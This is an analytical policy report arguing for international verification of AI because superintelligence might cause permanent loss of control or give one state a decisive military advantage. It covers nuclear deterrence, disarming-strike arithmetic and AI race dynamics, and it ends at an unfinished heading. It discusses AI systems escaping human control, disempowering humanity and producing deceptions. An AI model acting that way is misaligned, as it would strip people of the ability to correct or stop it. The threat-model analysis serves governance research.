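# Superintelligence as a reason for international verification of AI: permanent loss of control and decisive military advantage

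## The terms and the argument in outline

Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is a hypothetical form of AI that would greatly exceed human ability in all or nearly all strategically important tasks. Nobody has shown that such a system exists. Some researchers and officials nevertheless argue that governments should prepare for one together, because it could harm every state in a way that no state could repair. They warn that people might permanently lose control of the system, or that one government might use it to gain a military lead that no other government could counter. Nobody knows how likely either harm is, and proponents see this uncertainty as a reason to start early on verification, which means ways, accepted by all states involved, to check whether each is keeping to agreed rules.

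The vocabulary needs some care because it comes partly from computer science and partly from arms control, and because the US government gave an old word a new meaning in September 2026.

### Superintelligence, AGI and frontier models

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) define superintelligence as AI systems that substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and favour an eventual international halt to the most advanced AI development. Their definition compares AI with humanity as a whole, a much higher standard than one gifted person. But it covers only strategically relevant activities, so a system that outclassed every government, army and laboratory at planning, hacking, weapons design and research would count even if it was poor at writing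 fiction.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as a human across the board, which is less than superintelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, a news explainer, places it between "narrow" AI, which does single tasks, and superintelligence. Researchers disagree about where AGI begins, but they generally put the terms in this order. The step from AGI to superintelligence may be long or short, but much of the worry about superintelligence rests on the idea that it would be short, since a machine as capable as a human at everything would also be as capable at building AI.

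The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* applies the term "frontier AI" to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones at many tasks. Because this definition compares models with one another, some models always qualify. A rule about frontier AI would therefore apply to existing models as soon as it took effect, whereas a rule about superintelligence might not apply to anything for years, or ever. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described the latest frontier models as extremely good at particular actions but still nowhere near superintelligence. That is a journalist's judgement, not a measurement, and forecasters differ widely about how far away superintelligence is.

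### What the US government means by "SI"

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, reports, websites and policy papers.

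Section 3 of the order, which appears in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, uses "SI" to mean whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the order does not claim that superintelligence in the researchers' sense has arrived. The legal category is wide enough to include spam filters and film recommendation software, because the U.S. Code's *Definitions* covers any machine-based system that can pursue objectives people have set and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

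The definition may change. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a 2 November briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could enact. In the meantime, the order does not change any statute or bind any private party, although Trump wrote on 8 October that the White House regards anyone who still says "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY".

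The administration uses "SI" to mean the whole field of AI, not only superintelligence, a machine that nobody is known to have built. This is a practical problem for international verification, because anyone who reads an American document from after September 2026 has to work out from its contents whether it concerns AI in general or superintelligence. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on the day of the order, covers internal controls and outside audits for frontier models of the kind that companies already train and deploy. The "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" is about the risks and benefits of "SI", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), so the two governments could hold every session without discussing superintelligence.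 China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" and continued to write "artificial intelligence" in the same statement, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported.

### The two dangers and their first statements

Permanent loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no way to regain it. Barnett and Scher describe it as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that conflict with humanity's collective interests, and they think human extinction would be the likely result. The definition also covers a world in which people survive but can no longer correct or switch off the systems that run it. It excludes temporary losses of control, such as an AI agent escaping its restrictions until its operators shut it down a few days later.

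I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

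Good's essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But his proviso already contains the later worry. Oddly, he expected the instructions for controlling the machine to come from the machine itself. If it turned out not to be docile, people would lack the instructions he was relying on, and by then the machine would be cleverer than they were.

The best-known source for the military danger is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. Bostrom asked what would happen if one AI project pulled ahead of all the others. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He argued that the outcome depended largely on how fast AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If this took days, the leading project would probably have no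 competitor at the same stage, and even a modest head start could become decisive. If it took decades, rivals would have time to copy, steal or catch up.

Decisive military advantage is a lead large enough for one state to disarm or coerce every rival without facing unacceptable retaliation. Nuclear powers keep forces that are meant to survive an attack and strike back, so a state with better drones and faster planning than its rivals would not have a decisive advantage if it would still lose its cities in a war with them. The term is narrower than Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which also covers domination by economic or political means and could be held by a company or the AI system itself. If the AI system holds it, decisive strategic advantage overlaps with permanent loss of control. If a state holds it, people are still in command, but the rest of the world can no longer refuse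 their demands.

Barnett and Scher also list other dangers, including war between great powers, a stable global dictatorship, and terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The case for verifying restraint on superintelligence rests mainly on loss of control and military dominance, because neither seems to give the losers a second chance.

### Irreversible and international harm

A flood may carry off a town's bridges and ruin half its houses, but the town can recover because the water goes down by itself and people elsewhere still have the money and machinery to help. The town can then build a higher embankment. By contrast, the European rabbits released in Australia in the nineteenth century bred and spread far beyond the land of the people who had wanted them. Fences, poison and an imported virus have since cut their numbers, but nobody has managed to remove them.

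In this report, a harm is irreversible when the affected states cannot correct it afterwards by any means they would still have. Beforehand, a government may own data centres it can unplug, or missiles that deter an attack. Unplugging the data centres would no longer work after a permanent loss of control. If another state gained a decisive military advantage, the missiles would no longer deter it, and it could stop other states from building replacements. The cases differ because a dominant state might one day choose to give up its advantage, although its rivals could do nothing to bring that about.

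Both dangers are also international. A decisive military advantage is an advantage over every rival, including states that have never trained a model of their own. AI systems are software, which anyone with access can copy across a border in seconds, so a system that escaped human control in one country could spread to others. A government that banned superintelligence at home and enforced the ban perfectly would still be exposed to both dangers from laboratories abroad.

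### Verification, its target and its proxies

In a brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification in general terms as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". The Board is a group of independent scientists, and its brief does not necessarily reflect the UN's view. Verification relies on means that both sides accept. Spying also gives a government knowledge of a rival, but the rival has not agreed to be watched, and the government can rarely show its evidence.

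The Board names three functions for verification: detecting breaches, deterring them and building confidence. Detection is of little use unless it comes in time, so arms-control specialists ask about breakout time, which is how long a state would need, after starting to violate an agreement, to obtain what the agreement forbids. If breakout takes six months and inspectors need a year to notice, the state will already have what is forbidden by the time they find out. Deterrence works on a government that has not yet cheated and expects to be caught if it does. Confidence-building gives a state that is complying a way to prove it, which removes one reason for its rivals to race against a programme they wrongly suspect it of having.

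An inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may weaken the other by exposing its secrets. The Board calls this the transparency-security trade-off. Even the location of a data centre or the number of its chips can reveal something that a military would prefer to keep secret.

Inspectors also need a verification target, the activity or object whose presence or absence they must establish. In older arms control this was often a physical thing, such as a missile in a silo or a store of enriched uranium. No one has shown that superintelligence exists, so no inspector has seen an example, and governments have not agreed on a test for whether a given system qualifies. Inspectors also can't settle the question by examining the model itself, because many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly even for their developers, and the Board judges present methods for understanding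 their inner workings inadequate for showing anything reliably to another party. If the harm is irreversible, finding a finished superintelligence would be too late, so inspectors would need to detect that someone is on the way to building one.

Inspectors would therefore have to use a proxy, something they can measure in place of the real target. Police officers, for example, have no instrument that shows whether a driver is fit to drive, so they measure the alcohol in the driver's breath. The test will miss a sober driver who is falling asleep and catch the occasional drinker who was driving steadily. For AI the usual proxy is compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run a system. Developers count training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs need big data centres that are easier to find than an algorithm. A limit on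 compute could fail in the same two ways as a breath test, because a dangerous system might need less compute than the limit and a harmless one might need more.

The Board thinks inspectors could check, now or in the near future, how much compute a developer has and what it is for, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its safety procedures. These are facts about how people build and handle a model, and none of them directly establishes how capable the model is.

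### The argument step by step

With these terms in place, the case for international verification comes to five premises and a conclusion.

1. Developers may build superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence may lead to permanent loss of control, or it may give one state a decisive military advantage.
3. Either harm would cross borders and would be irreversible.
4. States will restrain themselves only if they can check that their rivals are restraining themselves too.
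5. The means of checking take years to prepare.
6. States should therefore start to prepare them now, while they are still uncertain whether the danger is real and when it might come.

The second premise includes two dangers, permanent loss of control and decisive military advantage, and either is enough for the argument. A general who thinks that engineers will always be able to switch a machine off can still fear a rival's machine, and a computer scientist with no opinion about the military balance can fear loss of control. Both would conclude that AI needs international verification, though they might want inspectors to look for different things.

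Waiting for convincing evidence of danger before building the checks works only if the warning time *W* is at least as long as the preparation time *T*. Suppose, for illustration, that the checks take four years to build and the evidence would appear two years before the danger itself. A government that waited for the evidence would have its inspectors ready two years late. Engineers can try to estimate *T*, although for checks built into chips, the expert estimates reported by the Board range from two years to never. Nobody has a dependable estimate of *W*. The advocates treat this uncertainty as a reason not to wait, because a government cannot count on getting enough warning, whereas in many policy disputes doubt about a danger is a reason to delay spending.

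The conclusion is that states should be ready to check each other's AI development, which leaves open what they should do with that ability. Barnett and Scher would use it for a halt, but they argue that people who doubt the danger should also want states to be able to stop AI development together if they ever decide to. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the military danger just as seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but rely more on threats than on treaties. They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Barnett and Scher doubt that such a standoff would stay stable unless each side could see the other's projects clearly.

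## Decisive military advantage: the claim in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025)

Bostrom attributed a decisive strategic advantage to whichever AI project outran its competitors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) ask what a state could do with such a project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI. They argue that a state could use superintelligence to speed up every later military invention, which would make it more than one new weapon. They compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

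"Superintelligence Strategy" calls such a breakthrough a "superweapon" and distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at that state's mercy. Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive against every rival, but subnuclear dominance would be enough against a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

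Hendrycks and colleagues class three kinds of weapon as subnuclear: cyberweapons that wreck a country's infrastructure, electromagnetic pulse devices and next-generation drones. They suggest AI might also counter nuclear forces by finding hidden submarines and missile launchers, deceiving a rival about what is happening, or making a missile shield work. They also allow for "unknown unknowns", superweapons that nobody can yet describe. They present most of these as possibilities, using "may", "might" and "could".

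In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon complains that open-ended possibilities are hard to argue with. He compares the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI may do anything that physics allows, someone can always imagine a way past any defence, leaving little for policy to discuss. Fearon looks for things that even a superintelligence could not do. If a general chooses his line of attack by tossing a coin in a closed room, no machine outside can predict the choice with certainty before the order goes out. He also thinks that no machine could predict with certainty whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year, because the answer depends on too many hidden interactions. He admits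 that these limits are loose. They still matter for nuclear forces, because commanders can deliberately use randomness and concealment.

### Faster research and better drones

Most of the routes to a superweapon start with faster research. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, nominally equivalent to a million researchers. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, they argue, a decade of AI progress would fit into a year. A state whose recursion produced superintelligence could then use it to develop weapons.

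There is some evidence that AI's abilities are spreading from software to other fields of engineering. Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that Anthropic is training its AI models on electrical engineering and has advertised their ability to do 3D modelling, and that OpenAI has made discoveries in mathematics and physics. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects that one engineer will be able to do the work of many by leaving most tasks to AI agents. But he concedes that AI's abilities are mature in software and much newer in other engineering fields.

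Drones are the superweapon on the list most like what armies already have. Azerbaijan used them to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Ukraine has used them to slow Russian advances. Fearon expects AI to bring further gains of this sort, and he guesses that they will favour the defence, because attacking troops must cross ground where better sensors can find them. He sees possible exceptions. For example, China might use AI-enhanced targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An army with such an advantage might win a war over an island or a border province, but it still could not safely march on the capital of a nuclear-armed state.

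### Cyberattack

Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy research organisation, told a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 about a possible "wonder weapon". His testimony, Mitre (2025), *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. A state with such a model might manage a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so thorough that the victim could not strike back in cyberspace.

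Mitre and Predd list wonder weapons as one of five problems. The others are a broad shift in the balance of power, amateurs who learn to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act on their own, and a race that makes war more likely. Fearon uses the same list and thinks that neither a wonder weapon nor a shift in the balance of power is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race. He thinks governments should put more effort into the threat from amateurs.

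By 2026 AI could do part of what Mitre had described. Anthropic's Mythos model showed that AI can find software vulnerabilities, and Pimpale cites it as a danger to the systems that warn a nuclear state of an attack. He thinks an attacker is unlikely to hack such a system outright, but might use the flaws to confuse its operators, delay them or make them doubt what they see. Even a short delay could matter, because by his calculation a missile fired from a submarine on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes.

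Disabling a nuclear arsenal takes much more than finding a flaw in a program. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official for technology and national security, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive AI. They explained their reasons in an interview recorded that November for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The American nuclear command network alone has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. An intruder would probably need to stay inside such a network for a long time, and if the victim noticed, it might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real network, so it would have to practise on a copy built from whatever it knew about some of the most secret systems in the world.

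Even a successful attack on the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if its leadership was gone. Fearon adds that a state can repair its communications, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons themselves, or topple the government, before the repairs were finished.

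The easiest targets for AI-assisted hacking are civilian. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water companies often leave known software flaws unfixed for years because their systems cannot stop for repairs. A state that wrecked a rival's power grid would do terrible harm, but it would leave the rival with its warheads and a strong reason to use them. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix their own flaws, and Winter-Levy considers it an open question whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Fearon concedes one worrying case, in which a state's AI could clear every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's military communications. That would give the state a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a short time, but he does not know whether it is realistic.

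### Hunting submarines and missile launchers

A strategic monopoly would require the means to disarm a nuclear-armed rival before it could retaliate, which planners call a "splendid first strike". According to Pimpale, the attacker would have to destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, keep the rival from launching on warning, and stop any surviving missiles, all at the same time. Its leaders would also have to be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

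Submarines are the hardest of these targets. As Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, a searcher has to cover tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar hardly penetrates seawater. The searcher therefore has to listen for vessels built to be quiet. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that detect submarines' wakes.

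Pimpale thinks that a state with cheap enough satellites could sweep the oceans in this way. Radar satellites would look for wakes, and laser satellites would look for the submarines themselves, down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Neither could follow a submarine continuously, so the attacker would also need underwater drones, and today's drones cannot operate well enough on their own. Winter-Levy objects that watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and that many sensors would have to sit in waters where the other side could sabotage them. The submarine's owner can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon passes on a simpler suggestion, that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

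There is a stronger case that AI could help find the missile launchers that Russia and China move around on large trucks. The United States probably has more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is good at picking out one kind of truck from a large number of images. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks or driving the real ones faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

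AI may help hide military forces as much as it helps find them. Hendrycks and colleagues include a "fog of war machine", AI that produces elaborate deceptions, among the superweapons that might undermine deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports the opposite view from Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that better deception would make an attacker less sure of its targets, so deterrence could hold. The two views are compatible, because the result depends on who does the deceiving. An attacker might use false signals to cover its preparations, but the defender has the easier job, since it only has to leave the attacker in doubt about a few weapons.

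Deterrence also depends on what the defender believes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the American general John Shanahan warns that if an adversary's AI could reliably locate submerged missile submarines, a state might become less confident that it could retaliate. A government that had lost this confidence might put its forces on hair-trigger alert even if most of its submarines were still safe.

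### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A calculation shows how well the attacker's weapons would have to work. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads that might survive an attack, and the attacker destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is *p*³⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
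|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | about 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | about 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | about 97% |

A weapon system that succeeded 99 times in 100 against hidden submarines and moving trucks would be remarkable, but an attacker that relied on it would still fail to disarm its rival completely about 19 times in 20. For a 95% chance of complete success, the system could fail no more than about once in every 6,000 attempts.

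The formula assumes that each warhead's survival is independent of the others', but real warheads share submarines, bases and radio links. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200. Suppose the 300 warheads are on three submarines, 100 on each, and the attacker has the same 99% chance of destroying each submarine. The chance that no warhead survives rises from 5% to 97%, although the average number of survivors is still three. The attacker would fail much less often, but any failure would leave it facing at least 100 warheads. This helps to explain why nuclear states spread their weapons over many vessels and vehicles.

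One mistake can also make many shots fail at once. Suppose an attacker's AI finds and destroys 99.9% of warheads in every simulation, but there is a 10% chance that the rival has discovered how to fool it, in which case it would destroy only 90%. The chance of complete success falls from 74% to about 67%. More seriously, the attacker now runs a one-in-ten risk of facing some 30 surviving warheads. Better sensors would remove that risk only if they also ruled out the deception. Fearon stresses that nobody can test a disarming strike in advance. Thousands of steps have to work together the first time, against an enemy trying to make them fail.

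Specialists disagree about how many surviving nuclear weapons are enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy says the dominant view among academics is that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. US government policy has long favored "damage limitation" instead. Its supporters see an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and think a state that could limit its losses could make more believable threats. No calculation can settle this disagreement, because what losses are unacceptable depends on the leaders and what they are fighting about. A president might refuse to risk one city for a distant ally but risk several if he believed his own country was about to fall under foreign rule.

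### Missile defence and cheaper production

With a missile shield, an attacker's first strike would not need to destroy as many warheads. If the strike destroyed 99% of the 300 warheads and the shield stopped 90% of the rest, the chance that none got through would be about 74%, the same as for a strike that destroyed 99.9% without a shield. A state that struck first might therefore benefit from a shield that would be useless against a full attack.

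Nobody has built a shield that could stop a large nuclear attack. According to Lalwani, the defenders would have less than 30 minutes to detect and destroy perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy adds that the attacker could often build decoys more cheaply than the defenders could build interceptors. He cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recall the failure of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American attempt during the Cold War to make nuclear missiles obsolete. A rival could also get around even a perfect missile shield. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon points out that a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle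 drugs.

The strongest reply to these objections is economic. Hendrycks and colleagues expect advanced AI chips to become a measure of national power, because a state with enough of them could run AI agents in place of a skilled workforce. But wealth alone has not enabled countries to make nuclear-armed states obey them. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, as Winter-Levy notes, and they have had little success making its government do anything it strongly opposes.

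Pimpale tries to show how wealth might give a state the means for a disarming strike. He thinks states have been unable to carry out such a strike mainly because of its cost, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. He asks how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defence is much more expensive than attack. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000, defence would become much cheaper than attack.

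But cutting the interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000 would be a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one. The interceptor would then cost $1 million, as much as the missile, and the rival could still add decoys.

Pimpale's evidence for the tenfold saving also has a gap. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much they spend on brainwork: 28 to 48 percent goes on research and development, and 21 or 22 percent on administration. If AI made all of this free and changed nothing else, the companies would still spend between a third and a half of what they do now, a twofold or threefold saving. The rest would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale thinks it could, and gives the example of the star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can sell for more than $100,000,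 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But part of the difference pays for testing, and a government relying on the equipment to protect its cities would surely want more testing than a satellite company does.

None of this refutes Pimpale's main point. A state that could build satellites, drones and interceptors at a third of its rival's cost would put real pressure on that rival, and an AI that greatly exceeded human ability might find savings that today's accounts do not suggest. But his numbers are better evidence for a costly arms race than for the end of nuclear deterrence.

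### From a design to a working force

Even if a superintelligence produced a brilliant design for a swarm of drones, people would still have to build factories, order materials, train crews and decide how the drones should work with an army's other equipment. Fearon stresses that each step involves many small decisions by people and organisations with different interests and private information. He expects the most important military benefit of AI to go to whichever state makes its arms industry much more efficient, and he thinks this depends more on government and society than on the AI.

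To Mitre, history similarly suggests that the ability to adopt a new technology matters more than inventing it first, so the first country to have superintelligence might not gain the most from it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks China might deliberately let American companies take the lead, copy what they learn and try to put it to better use. He assumes that major armed forces would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely after it arrived.

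These delays would shrink if AI systems ran the factories and made the decisions. A government that handed over this much would turn intelligence into military force faster, but it would also run a greater risk of permanently losing control of those systems.

### Temporary and permanent leads

According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, whether the leader would ever have a usable advantage depends on how fast AI progress turns into military capability and how fast rivals adapt. If rivals are slower, a "window of vulnerability" opens. As a hypothetical example, the leading state might need three years to put up a network of satellites that can find submarines. If its rival noticed the launches after one year and needed four more to build countermeasures, the rival's submarines would be exposed from the end of the third year to the end of the fifth. If the rival needed only two more years, the window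 would never open.

A window could open without warning if the breakthrough were in software. Satellites and interceptors take years to build and anyone can see them being launched, but a state that used AI to get more out of intelligence it already collected would show little outward sign. Winter-Levy thinks larger windows might appear this way. He and Lalwani also say that a very fast takeoff, in which AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, could change their conclusion about deterrence, which depends on defenders having time to respond. Even then, they think, the laws of physics would apply and governments would be slow to trust an untested weapon.

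The United States has had temporary military advantages before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes much better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly realise, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The navy could never have found all of them at once, and the advantage did not last. The United States also had a monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, and never used it to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to moral and political restraint. American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war.

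Hendrycks and colleagues think that an AI lead might be different and could last for years "or indefinitely". Faster progress makes a given head start a bigger advantage. If AI research went ten times faster, a state six months ahead would have the equivalent of five years' progress at the old pace, and a rival could not catch up just by working as fast as the leader. However, the rival can be safe from conquest without catching up in AI, as long as it keeps a few warheads that the leader cannot find. One state could therefore stay permanently ahead in AI without gaining a permanent military advantage.

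A temporary military lead would become permanent only if the state that held it used it to stop others from recovering, for example by destroying their nuclear forces and then forbidding them to rebuild. That would take a political decision as well as a technical lead, and a cautious government might let its lead lapse without acting. Its rivals could not count on this restraint, and they could not test its intentions until it already had the lead, when they would have no good way to respond if they had guessed wrong.

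A rival might therefore act before it knew whether the advantage was real. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than its actual capabilities, and Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state which expected to lose its deterrent might feel it had to strike first. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far anyone else has got, so faster and more open progress might make the world safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors who hurry cut corners. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike do not settle their disagreement. If he is right, much of the fear is mistaken, but frightened governments would need some way to find that out.

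A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. If AGI breaks deterrence, the commentary argues, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because threatened states will take great risks to restore it. This argument is a little too simple, since a leader might still prefer winning a dangerous race to losing one, but it does show that winning is worth less than it seems.

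A treaty might deal with the problem before it came to that. Pimpale suggests limits on satellite networks, missile interceptors or the computing power that states use for military research. Satellites and interceptors would be fairly easy to count, whereas limits on computing power would require checking what data centres are doing, which is difficult. But Pimpale doubts that the leading state would accept any of these limits, because only its rivals would gain from them. His objection is strongest if the leader is sure that it is ahead, will stay ahead and has a lead that will be decisive. A government that doubted any of these things would have a reason to negotiate while its rivals still wanted something from it.

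## "The Manhattan Trap" (2024): racing, sabotage or agreement

Pimpale doubts that a leading state would accept limits on its military AI, because only its rivals would gain from them. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford argue that the leader would gain from limits too. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a similar programme to win the race to AGI.

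Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Without these assumptions nobody would have much reason to race, so they ask what else follows from them.

The assumption of a decisive military advantage holds only if the advantage comes in a sudden leap, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress, and if it can defeat nuclear deterrence. Anyone who agrees with Fearon that this is unlikely can reject the assumption, but doing so also removes the main military reason for racing.

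### The dangers of a race

If superintelligence would leave a nuclear power defenceless, that power has a strong reason to stop a rival's project while it still can. It might hack or bomb data centres and chip factories, betting that the rival would not answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

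"The Manhattan Trap" identifies only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, none of them attractive. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no one to race against. Second, it might hide the project, but rivals could watch its power use, supply chains and researchers, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. Third, China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win the race itself, but the race would then be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Espionage makes matters worse, because the leader loses its lead if rivals can steal its work, and they have more reason to use force if they cannot.

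A race would also make loss of control more likely and more harmful. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if it escaped their control. The sudden leap in capability that gives the military advantage would leave engineers little time to adapt their methods of control, and competition would draw money and people away from that work. Katzke and Futerman claim only that the assumptions behind the race make loss of control more likely, and do not estimate how likely it is.

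Even a project that avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence would put enormous power in a few hands. Whoever could use the system against foreign armies could also use it in a coup at home. This argument is aimed at Americans who want to win the race in order to protect democracy from China. It might be less persuasive to a government that already concentrates power, though its leaders might still worry about what the project's managers would do.

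A state must avoid all three of these dangers to win. If it had a hypothetical 80% chance of avoiding each one, its chance of avoiding all three would be only about 51%.

### Why a promise would not be enough

The leading state might try to calm its rivals by promising never to use superintelligence against them. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why such promises can fail. War is costly, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon gave two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to find one. They hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve to get a better deal, and they sometimes cannot trust each other to keep a deal once the balance of power has changed. He called the second a commitment problem.

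Suppose two states dispute a territory that will yield $10 billion a year for the next ten years. Either could start a war now, with an even chance of winning the $100 billion, at a cost of $10 billion to each side. War is therefore worth $40 billion to each on average, so both would do better with an even split, which gives each $50 billion. But suppose one of them will become dominant after three years and could then take everything. Even if it gave its rival all the income until then, the rival would receive only $30 billion. The rival does better by fighting now, although both states would prefer an even split that lasted.

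The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons to advanced AI and treats the commitment problem as the more serious. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, illustrate the same point by saying that American assurances that a superintelligence was for peaceful use only would not reassure Russia. Some advocates of an American lead have not even offered such assurances. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written of "robust military superiority" leading to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

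Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Advanced chips could be another example, since a government that gave up its chips to settle one dispute might be too weak to resist demands in the next. An agreement would therefore have to stop any state from becoming dominant, because other states could put little trust in its promises about what it would do afterwards. Such a limit would also be easier to verify than a promise, because inspectors may be able to find out whether a government is building something but cannot check what its successors will want.

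### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

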